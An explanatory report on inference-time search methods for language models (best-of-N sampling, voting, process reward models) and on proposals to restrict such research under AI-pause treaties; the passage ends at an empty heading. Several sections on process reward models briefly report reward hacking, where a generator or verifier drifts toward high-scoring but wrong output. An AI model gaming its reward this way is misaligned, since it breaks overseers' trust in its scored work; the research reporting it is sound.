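# Best-of-N sampling, process reward models and tree search under restrictions on AI research

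## What are these search methods, and why would anyone restrict research on them?

Inference-time search is a family of techniques for getting better answers out of a trained language model without changing the model. A program draws several candidate answers from the model, scores them, and uses the scores to pick one or to decide what to try next. The simplest version, best-of-N sampling, keeps the highest-scoring of N complete answers. Other versions score a solution step by step with a second trained model (a process reward model), or build a tree of partial solutions and mostly extend the promising branches, as Monte Carlo tree search does. Chess engines, planners and theorem provers have used related procedures for decades.

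Some people who want governments to stop developers from building more capable AI have proposed limits on AI research as well as on computing power, and a few of their texts mention algorithms that run at inference time. Whether such a limit could apply to language models without also restricting ordinary computer science depends a good deal on what the methods consist of.

### How a language model produces an answer

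A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text produced so far, it assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program running the model draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop ends when the draw lands on a marker for the end of the answer, or at a length limit. For a prompt x and an answer y made of tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

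p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of inference-time algorithms, calls drawing an answer this way ancestral sampling.

Suppose a user wants a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. The user also has a test suite, a small set of inputs with the right outputs, such as 2 for [3, 1, 2] and 4 for [5, 5, 4]. The model has written `return sorted(` and two continuations are plausible. If the next token is `numbers`, the program will sort the list as it stands and take the second-to-last entry, which is wrong for [5, 5, 4] because both fives count. If the next token is `set`, the program will remove duplicates before sorting and give the right answer. Say the model gives the wrong token a score of 2, the right one a score of 1, and everything else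 a negligible score. It will then sample the wrong token about 73% of the time and the right one about 27% of the time, so two runs on the same prompt can produce different programs.

A setting called the temperature controls how much the draw varies. The program divides every score by the temperature before computing probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the right token's share falls to about 12%, and at 2 it rises to about 38%. As the temperature approaches zero, the program takes the highest-scoring token each time, which is called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding yields the same output on every run, so in this example it always produces the same bug.

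Searching for the answer with the highest overall probability does not fix this either. Welleck and colleagues describe machine-translation experiments in which an exact search for the most probable output often returned an empty string. They compare this to flipping a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but that sequence is still very unlikely to occur. High probability under the model is therefore a weak sign of a good answer, which is one reason to use a score from another source.

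All of this happens after training, which matters for the policy question. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its scores. Developers measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. Running the trained model, called inference, leaves the weights fixed and takes much less computation for each token. Drawing fifty programs takes roughly fifty times as much computation as drawing one, but adds nothing to the training total.

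### Proposer, verifier and procedure

Every method of this kind has a proposer that suggests candidates, a verifier that scores them, and a procedure that decides what to try next. In the programming example, the language model is the proposer and the test suite is the verifier. The program scores each candidate function by running it on the test inputs and counting how many outputs are right.

Search procedures can vary a lot even with the same proposer and verifier. Best-of-N sampling might draw twenty complete functions, test them all and keep the one that passes the most tests. A refinement procedure would draw one function, add the failing test to the prompt and ask for a repair. A step-by-step search would draw several opening lines, score each fragment and extend only the better ones. It needs a different verifier, though, because a test suite cannot run half a function. A tree search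 can also return to a fragment it set aside earlier if the current branch scores poorly.

Welleck and colleagues group such programs under the name meta-generation, since each one calls a simpler generator as a subroutine. Their first example is a few lines of code that prompt a model for five proofs by contradiction and five by induction, then prompt the same model to pick the best of the ten. The model both proposes and verifies the proofs, and the program treats it as a black box, sending in text and reading text back.

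How much a search can achieve depends heavily on the verifier. A test suite checks only the cases in it, so a useless function that just looks up the answers to the tested inputs would pass. Many tasks have no test suite, so developers train a substitute. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes an influential design in which a model learns to predict whether a proposed solution is correct, and the program keeps the candidate rated most likely to be correct. Welleck and colleagues describe two layers of approximation, in which a reward function approximates the user's notion of an acceptable answer and a scoring function approximates the reward. In the example, the user wants a function that works on every list, the tests cover only a few lists, and a trained verifier would predict whether the function passes the tests. An error in either approximation can lead the search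 to choose a bad candidate that scores well.

### Why a cap on training compute leads to limits on research

Proposals to halt AI usually start with training, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, would allow general AI systems above GPT-4's level only where developers can guarantee their safety, and one of its markers for that level is 10²⁵ FLOP of training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, is stricter. It would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor training above 10²² FLOP. For scale, Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early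 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A cap of this sort limits the number of operations, but developers keep getting more capability from each one. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and its training would fall below the monitoring threshold. Progress also comes in jumps. According to the same line of research, the transformer (the network design behind current language models) reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of average progress.

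Governments could respond by lowering the cap as algorithms improve, but Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible. They therefore propose slowing the algorithms too. They concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but defend it as necessary for a cap that lasts. The same concern appears in an earlier draft treaty for a moratorium, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which defines "algorithmic improvement" to include any advance in AI methods that reduces the computation required.

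Inference-time search raises a further problem because a count of training operations doesn't capture its gains. MIRI's draft deliberately leaves existing AI services running, and a better search procedure could make those models more capable without new training. Scher and colleagues count among the major risks to their agreement innovations that make much better use of inference, partly because such an advance might arrive with little warning. PauseAI warns that some "runtime innovations" could drastically change what people can do with existing models.

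The argument is weaker for search than for training. The threefold yearly figure measures improvement in training efficiency, not in search procedures. A search also has to use computation every time it runs to achieve its gains, whereas a more efficient training method benefits every later use of the model. The case for restricting research on search depends on how much a better search can add to a fixed model, which is an empirical question.

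### Activity, research and publication

A government that accepted the argument would still have to choose what to restrict.

A restriction could limit the running of searches. A company that draws fifty functions for each request and tests them all would then need permission, or would have to stay under a maximum number of draws. To enforce this, inspectors would have to know what chips are doing during ordinary service. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI system than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. Their draft concentrates on training because they judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. They say that controls on inference would become necessary for more capable systems.

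A restriction could instead limit research. If an engineer works out a better rule for choosing which half-written functions to extend, a research limit applies to that work even if nobody ever runs the rule at scale. Every older procedure remains free to use. Monitoring large clusters of chips would probably not detect the engineer's work. Welleck and colleagues write that research on meta-generation is widely accessible because it often needs only black-box access to a model, so a modest budget and an account with a model provider may be enough. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft calls software considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, and for that reason relies mainly on controlling hardware.

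A limit on publication is narrower. The engineer could invent the rule and the company could use it, but neither could describe it in a paper or release the code. PauseAI asks governments to consider such a limit for both training algorithms and runtime improvements, and suggests enforcing it by means similar to those used against illegal pornographic media. The limit slows the spread of a method but does little about a laboratory that already has it, and would even give that laboratory an advantage over its competitors. A proposal can combine these targets, as MIRI's draft does by treating publishing, like funding and teaching, as a way of assisting prohibited research.

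Research on inference-time search is hard to define in a rule because the search procedures are generic and only the proposer, the language model, is new. Welleck and colleagues note that the generator in best-of-N sampling is interchangeable. If a program that makes random edits to code replaces the language model, the same loop of proposing, testing and keeping the best still works. With a generator of legal chess moves, and a formula that evaluates the board as the verifier, a tree search plays chess. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) traces the practice in language generation back to beam search in 1976. A group that works on delivery routes might publish a better tree search without mentioning AI, and someone else could connect it to a language model the following week. Some of the research is easier to separate, such as work on verifiers that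 judge a language model's reasoning. But Scher and colleagues hope that their restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI, and for the search procedures themselves, that requires a definition that separates a method from its use with a general-purpose model.

### Where the law stands

No law found so far restricts research on these methods, though this finding is most certain for US federal law. The closest federal proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The House and Senate versions are both in committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

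The bill is mostly about AI systems and what companies do with them. As The Standard describes the House version, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system trained with 10²⁵ operations or more until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. A search program built around a released model doesn't change the model's weights, so it doesn't train or fine-tune the model in the usual sense. Whether it "modifies" the system would depend on the statutory definitions. The permanent ban raises a similar question. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities at or above the human level across a broad range of tasks. It is unclear whether that wording would cover a model that reaches that level only inside a search program.

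The part of the bill that comes closest to limiting research is a ban on "AI building AI", the use of AI systems to develop more capable ones. Casar told reporters about this ban, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. As he described it, the ban would apply to research done by AI systems, but not to a human engineer developing a new search procedure. For now, explicit language about inference algorithms comes from proposals such as PauseAI's and MIRI's.

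## How does best-of-N sampling work, and when does it stop helping?

Most of the limits on more elaborate searches already appear in best-of-N sampling. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write out the whole procedure in three lines:

1. Draw N answers to the prompt from the model, each independent of the others.
2. Score each answer with the verifier.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

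The only setting to choose is N, though the temperature has to be above zero, or all N answers would be the same. Because the answers are sampled independently, a company with enough chips can generate them all at once, and the user waits little longer than for a single answer.

### How often is at least one attempt right?

Suppose a model solves a particular problem with probability p on each attempt. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one is right is therefore

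1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.02 and k = 100, the chance of at least one success is about 87%. As a rule of thumb, 3/p attempts give a 95% chance, which is about 150 attempts here. If p is zero, more attempts will not help.

Pass@k, or coverage, is the average of this chance over a set of problems. It depends on how the successes are spread across the problems. A model that solves every problem 2% of the time has a pass@100 of about 87%. A model that solves half the problems 4% of the time and never solves the rest also averages 2% on a single attempt, but its pass@100 is about 49%.

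Putting a measured success rate into the formula underestimates pass@k on average, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Someone who tests the 2% model with 100 attempts will see no successes 13% of the time and wrongly conclude that p is zero. The usual fix is to draw n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. The estimate is then the chance that a random subset of k attempts includes at least one correct one, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

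Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured coverage with up to 10,000 attempts per problem in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems in one attempt and 7.1% of them at least once in 10,000. The Pythia models, an older family with less code in their training data, solved none of these problems in 10,000 attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs from public software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Repetition could be cheaper than using a better model. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for about $11, while one attempt per bug with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

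### Choosing by majority vote

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any sample is correct. To return a correct answer, the program also has to select it from the samples. The 56% result on SWE-bench Lite was obtained by using the benchmark's own tests to make that selection.

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, needs no verifier. The program ignores the reasoning in each attempt, counts the final answers and returns the most common one. This works for problems with short answers, such as a number, but not for essays or programs. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) reports that a vote among 40 attempts beat greedy decoding on arithmetic for all four models tested. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, PaLM-540B, a large Google model, scored 56.5% on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K with a single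 chain of reasoning and 74.4% with a vote of 40.

Majority voting picks the most common answer, so the right answer doesn't need more than half the votes. A model that is right 30% of the time will still win the vote if its wrong answers are scattered. But if one wrong answer is more common than the right one, extra votes lower accuracy. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote of three is right about 35% of the time, and a vote of 101 only about 2%. The steady improvement with N that the textbook lists as a property of voting occurs only on problems where the right answer is the most common. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) reports that nearly all the benefit of voting comes within the first few dozen attempts, and that going on to 256 can lower accuracy on problems where a wrong answer is the most common.

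*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) gives an extreme example. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, generated 200 solutions to a problem from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The wrong answer, 1, came up 124 times and the right answer, 601, came up once, so a vote would choose the wrong answer.

Brown and colleagues saw the same gap across a whole benchmark. On MATH, a set of harder word problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. They tried to pick out the right answers by voting, with a reward model, and with a combination of the two. The largest gain from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%, less than one percentage point for a hundred times as much computation. Some of the coverage could come from lucky guesses, since only the final answer counted.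 But when the researchers read 105 correct-scoring solutions to the easier GSM8K problems, over 90% had sound reasoning that a better verifier could have recognized.

### False positives put a ceiling on accuracy

Now suppose there is a verifier that accepts or rejects each answer, such as a test suite. Call the share of right answers that it accepts t, and the share of wrong answers that it accepts f. Of all attempts, a fraction pt are right and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. The probability that an accepted answer is right is therefore

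pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 1% of sampled answers are right (p = 0.01), and the verifier accepts every right answer (t = 1) and 1% of wrong ones (f = 0.01). Because wrong answers are 99 times as common as right ones, the probability that an accepted answer is right is only 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0099), or about one half. On a problem with p = 0.5, 99% of the answers the same verifier accepts would be right.

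The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. More attempts make the program more likely to accept an answer, but an accepted answer is no more likely to be right. In the example, a search with 100 attempts returns a right answer about 44% of the time, a wrong one 43% of the time and nothing otherwise. With unlimited attempts, it returns a right answer about 50% of the time. This limit disappears only when f is zero, as it is for a program that checks formal proofs. In that case, rejecting some right answers only makes the search longer.

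Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on short programming tasks. Each of their two benchmarks has an original version with few tests and an extended version with many more. They sampled 50 to 200 programs for most tasks, kept those that passed the original tests, and ran them on the extended tests. One task, for example, asks for the positive numbers in a list. A program that converted decimals to whole numbers passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the extended ones.

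Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often false positives. For some of these models, passing programs were right less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so resampling against those tests can't bring them up to GPT-4o's accuracy, whatever the budget. Stroebl and colleagues also gave one point for a right program and subtracted four for a wrong one that passed. The best number of attempts was then five or fewer for all four models they compared, even with free computation. With smaller penalties the best number was much higher for some models, so it depends on how much harm a bug does. The experiments cover only code and use human-written tests, which a programmer rarely has for a new task.

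The share of false positives grew with the number of attempts, even though the attempts are independent, because problems differ in difficulty. The program finishes the easy ones within a few attempts. The remaining problems have a low p, for which the formula gives a higher share of false positives. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. When human experts regraded answers that a verifier had accepted, they found a higher share of false positives on problems that had needed more attempts. Language models acting as judges underestimated this share.

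### Trained verifiers and how far selection moves the output

A trained verifier usually gives a graded score instead of a yes or no. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built one for GSM8K, a benchmark they introduced in the same paper, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They fine-tuned a language model on the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and labelled every solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model to predict the label. This second model is an outcome reward model because it learns from final answers rather than from judgments on each step. On new problems, they ran best-of-N with N = 100.

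With this verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model giving one answer. Cobbe and colleagues equate the gain to a 30-fold increase in model size. But generating and checking 100 solutions with 6-billion-parameter models takes roughly seven times as much computation as generating one answer of similar length with the larger model.

Accuracy rose until about 400 solutions per problem, then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search is more likely to find wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They got better results by taking a vote among several top-ranked solutions, using the top three to five out of 100 or about the top 30 out of 3,200.

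To compare such effects across values of N, researchers measure how far selection moves the model's output, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the answers the search returns, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the search to its probability under the plain model.

For best-of-N this has a simple form. Give each answer a rank v between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's answers that score below it. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank. The best of N draws falls below v only if all N do, which has probability v^N, so its density at v is Nv^(N−1). That density is also the ratio, and averaging its logarithm gives

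KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

At N = 16 this is about 1.8 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. At N = 1,000 it is 5.9, and at N = 60,000 it is 10. The formula is exact if no two answers tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is an upper bound in general. For example, if a model always gives the same answer, best-of-N doesn't change its distribution of answers at all. Best-of-N can also make an answer at most N times as likely as it was.

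### Why a larger search can return worse answers

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied the decline in more detail. Human judgments are expensive, so the researchers replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" models on the results. They then ran best-of-N with a proxy as the verifier and used the gold model to score the answer the proxy picked.

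As N grew, the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score fitted the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from runs with N up to 1,000, then tested it on a run with N up to 60,000, and it held. Larger proxies and more training data improved the gold score. The gold model is itself only a stand-in for people, though, and its labels had none of the random inconsistency of human ones.

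The fall in true quality requires the proxy's errors to be worse among the top-scoring answers. If the score were the true quality plus independent noise, both following a bell curve, picking the top score would partly select for noise, but true quality would still rise with the score on average.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) argues that, for problems with right and wrong answers, this depends on which kind of answer is more common at the highest scores. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common overall, right ones score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 2. At a score of 2, right answers outnumber wrong ones by two to one. At a score of 4, wrong ones outnumber right ones by six to one. A small search mostly returns answers that score near 2, while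 a large search returns answers that score near 4 or higher.

In terms of the formula for yes/no verifiers, increasing N is like raising the pass mark. Both t and f fall, and the answers keep improving only as long as f falls faster than t. The paper also derives a way to estimate the risk of drawing too many answers from the scores alone, without knowing which answers are right.

### Better selection rules and better scorers

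Huang and colleagues prove how the two effects trade off. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the gap between best-of-N and a good reference policy is

C/N + ε√N

Here C measures how rarely the model produces good answers, and ε is the scorer's typical error on the model's output. C/N shrinks because more draws are more likely to include a good answer, while ε√N grows because they are also more likely to include a badly overrated one. The best N is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so cutting the scorer's error to an eighth justifies only four times as many draws. They also construct cases where the loss does grow this way, and note that the turning point for a given prompt may be impossible to know in advance.

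An alternative called InferenceTimePessimism replaces the last step of best-of-N. It picks at random from the answers that score above a threshold, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked, rather than always taking the top one. A separate setting controls how strongly the score affects those odds, so increasing N no longer makes the choice depend more on the scorer. The method's theoretical guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows.

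In practice, the reward model mattered more than the rule. Huang and colleagues ran both rules on GSM8K with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and a budget of 8,192 draws. With the weakest of four reward models, plain best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single draw, while the new rule raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model on this task, plain best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new rule by 12.4%. Across their tests, many of the differences between the rules were within statistical error. This bears on proposals to restrict research on inference algorithms, because in these tests changing the search procedure added much less than using a better reward model.

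Improving the scorer also takes a lot of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that the peak gold-score gain fits a straight line in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Over the range tested, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) grows by only about 40% while the amount of data grows 500-fold.

### Language models that check their own answers

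A developer can ask a language model to check the answers instead of training a scorer. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each question and then check each one up to 50 times. They prompted the model to rewrite the solution as a formal proof and look for errors. When the top candidates were nearly tied, the model compared them in pairs.

| Method | AIME 2024 | MATH | LiveBench Math | LiveBench Reasoning |
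|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 1 of 15 | 426 of 500 | 104 of 200 | 63 of 140 |
| Majority vote of 200 | 4 of 15 | 460 of 500 | 118 of 200 | 75 of 140 |
| Self-checking of 200 | 8 of 15 | 467 of 500 | 135 of 200 | 97 of 140 |

These are single runs, and the AIME column is based on 15 questions. On MATH, self-checking without the paired comparisons scored 457, slightly below the vote. The full procedure would have cost about $650 per question at the prices of the time. Discarding weak candidates early cut that to about $200, and using a smaller model as the checker cut it to $12.

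On questions where at least one candidate was right, the checker also got better at choosing as the number of candidates grew. Zhao and colleagues call this implicit scaling, and explain that a larger pool is more likely to contain a clearly written right solution, which is easier to confirm. On the AIME problem that voting couldn't solve, the single right solution got an average score of 98%, against 76% for the best-rated wrong answer. This need not contradict the decline that Cobbe and colleagues found, which began only beyond 400 solutions, because Zhao and colleagues stopped at 200. They also left out questions that voting already answered correctly. Their result shows that with a good checker the decline can start at a larger number of candidates, but not that it never starts.

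Averaging many checks removes a verifier's random mistakes, but not the ones it makes every time. A second, different verifier can help catch those. If two verifiers each accept 10% of wrong answers and their errors are unrelated, only 1% of wrong answers will pass both. If they tend to accept the same wrong answers, the second adds little. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) therefore measures how strongly repeated checks are correlated before deciding how to divide a budget between more answers and more checks. *FUSE* (2026) combines several verifiers without labelled examples. It also notes that developers train models using the same combination of repeated sampling and imperfect checking, so a better verifier can be useful there too.

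## How do process reward models work, and are they a safety method or a capability method?

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model gives the finished solution a single score. A program can use the step scores to find where a solution goes wrong, or to drop a bad solution before the language model finishes writing it.

### Scoring a solution step by step

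To train a process reward model, developers need solutions split into steps and a label for each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their generator to start each step on a new line. People can label the steps, or a program can do it by having a model finish the solution several times from the end of a given step and counting how many of the continuations reach the right answer. A language model then learns to predict the label at the end of each step.

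Suppose the question is what it costs to fence a square garden with sides of 4 metres, at $5 a metre. A model answers:

1. The garden is a square with sides of 4 metres.
2. The length of the fence is the area of the garden, 4 × 4 = 16 metres.
3. At $5 a metre, 16 metres cost 16 × 5 = $80.
4. The fence costs $80.

The answer is right by luck. The fence follows the perimeter, 4 + 4 + 4 + 4, which happens to be 16 as well. For a garden with sides of 5 metres, the same reasoning would give $125 instead of the correct $100.

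An outcome reward model's training data labels a solution like this "right" because its final answer is right, so the model might score it 0.9. A process reward model trained on human labels for each step might score the four steps 0.99, 0.10, 0.85 and 0.90.

To rank solutions, the program has to combine each solution's step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them and treat the product as the probability that every step is correct, which here is about 0.08. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the lowest score, here 0.10. A solution that used the perimeter and scored 0.99, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97 would get 0.88 by the product and 0.95 by the minimum, so it would win either way. The choice matters more when solutions differ in length. The product ranks a solution with four steps at 0.80 each (0.41) above one with twenty steps at 0.95 each (0.36), while the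 minimum favours the longer solution.

The program can use these numbers to rerank finished solutions, as in best-of-N sampling, or to prune unfinished ones. It could abandon the fence solution after step 2 and use the computation for a new attempt. Pruning does not always improve results. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in early experiments, selecting after every step gave 1–2% more wrong answers than selecting among full solutions. When the scorer wrongly rejects a step, the search loses every solution that would have followed from it.

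### What human step labels added

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found little difference in final answers between outcome and process reward models. They drew 96 solutions to each GSM8K problem from a 70-billion-parameter model. Selecting among them with an outcome reward model left 14.8% of final answers wrong, compared with 14.1% for a process reward model. Annotators had marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. That was too few to train the process model from scratch, so the researchers started from the outcome model's weights.

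The team also had people check the reasoning behind the right answers. They found at least one wrong step in 4.4% of these with the outcome model and 3.5% with the process model, a gap much smaller than the disagreement between raters. The outcome model had largely learned to judge steps by itself. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect this is because recognising a bad step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer.

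The kind of feedback made more difference in training the generator. Among models that had never trained on human-written solutions, those rewarded only for correct final answers used flawed reasoning in 12.4% of their correct solutions, even after reranking. One such solution included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the correct answer, 12. Rewarding high scores from the outcome model instead lowered the rate to 5.5%. But models that had first imitated human solutions ended up between 3.4% and 3.8% whichever reward followed, so step-level rewards had no visible advantage there.

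Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger generator, harder problems and far more labels. They collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first error. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that the current process model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each.

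| Selection method | 500 MATH problems, 1,860 solutions each | 234 recent exam questions, 100 solutions each |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Process reward model | 78.2% | 72.9% |

The two reward models in the table were trained on different data. The outcome model's set was about ten times larger and was not deliberately selected to include deceptive solutions. For a fairer test, Lightman and colleagues used the large process model in place of human annotators and trained small reward models on identical solutions. Step labels beat outcome labels at every dataset size. This is better evidence that step labels themselves help, although here a model supplied them.

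### Labels without annotators

Human labels are expensive, so in Math-Shepherd, Wang and colleagues replaced them by having a model finish each partial solution eight times. A "hard" label marks the step as good if any continuation reaches the right answer, while a "soft" label records the share that do. The paper defines a step's quality as its potential to lead to the right answer, which is different from being correct. In the fence example, almost any continuation from "16 metres" arrives at $80, so step 2 would score at or near the maximum under either rule.

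The researchers labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand, and hard labels based on four continuations agreed with 86% of their labels. Agreement fell with more continuations, probably because a bad step is labelled good if even one continuation reaches the right answer by luck.

When choosing among 256 solutions to each MATH problem, the process model beat an outcome model by about two to four percentage points, depending on which model generated the solutions. It was also useful for training. The single-attempt accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small model, rose from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH when it trained on step rewards, and to 31.3% when it trained on outcome rewards. After the step-reward training, however, using the process model to select solutions gave lower accuracy on MATH than a majority vote, 41.1% against 42.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original process model was no longer good enough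 to judge the improved generator.

### Why DeepSeek dropped them, and what came next

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on the Chinese reasoning model, lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how research projects developed, gives the reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and so is judging whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a trained scorer as a reward also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", where the generator drifts towards text that scores well without being right, and retraining the scorer complicates the process. For R1-Zero, the first version, DeepSeek used simple rules that checked the final answer and the format.

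*DeepSeek-R1* concludes that process reward models are good at reranking answers and can help guide a search, but that their gains in large-scale reinforcement learning were too small for the extra computation. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a model's weights to make highly rated outputs more likely. The finding is about that kind of training, so it is not evidence against using process reward models at inference time.

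In much of the later work, verifiers write out their reasoning. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a two-stage design in which the verifier writes a critique of a step and then uses it to score the step. This design addresses a known weakness of process reward models. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), earlier research had found that they usually failed on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. A separately trained scorer may not be necessary. For example, the verifier in *PRISM* (2026) is a prompted model that marks each step +1, 0 or −1 and is instructed to fail every later step that depends on a wrong one.

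DeepSeek itself returned to the idea in November 2025. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted a way to reward written proofs, which may have no final number to check. Their verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and then scores the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians scored the first proofs used to train it. A verifier rewarded only for matching those scores could still earn full reward on a bad proof while listing flaws that weren't there, so the team trained a second model to check whether the listed flaws were real. They then used the verifier's scores to reward a proof generator. In the last two training rounds, automatic labels replaced all the human ones.

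For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and 4,096 critiques, 64 for each proof. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. By the mathematicians' grading, it solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. These scores combine the effects of training and search. The verifier gives one score per proof, so it is not strictly a process reward model, but its critiques locate errors as a process reward model would.

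Researchers still raise DeepSeek's other complaints. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes step scores as often noisy. *VeriGate* (2026) describes process reward models as prone to bias and reward hacking, and tries to add their feedback without losing the reliability of checked final answers. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned scorer with a program that checks each step against a declared specification, which works only where someone can write one.

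Researchers also have not settled what counts as a step outside mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research is still concentrated on formal reasoning, and it trains a verifier for systems that look up documents, where a step must be both logical and supported by the retrieved text. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) covers agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks, and scores their intermediate outputs against the task's conditions and the recorded evidence.

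Process and outcome models have become harder to tell apart. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a verifier to label every step, but rewards it only for predicting whether the final answer is right. The verifier learns to judge the steps because doing so helps with that prediction, much as in DeepMind's 2022 experiment.

### Permitted safety research or prohibited capability research?

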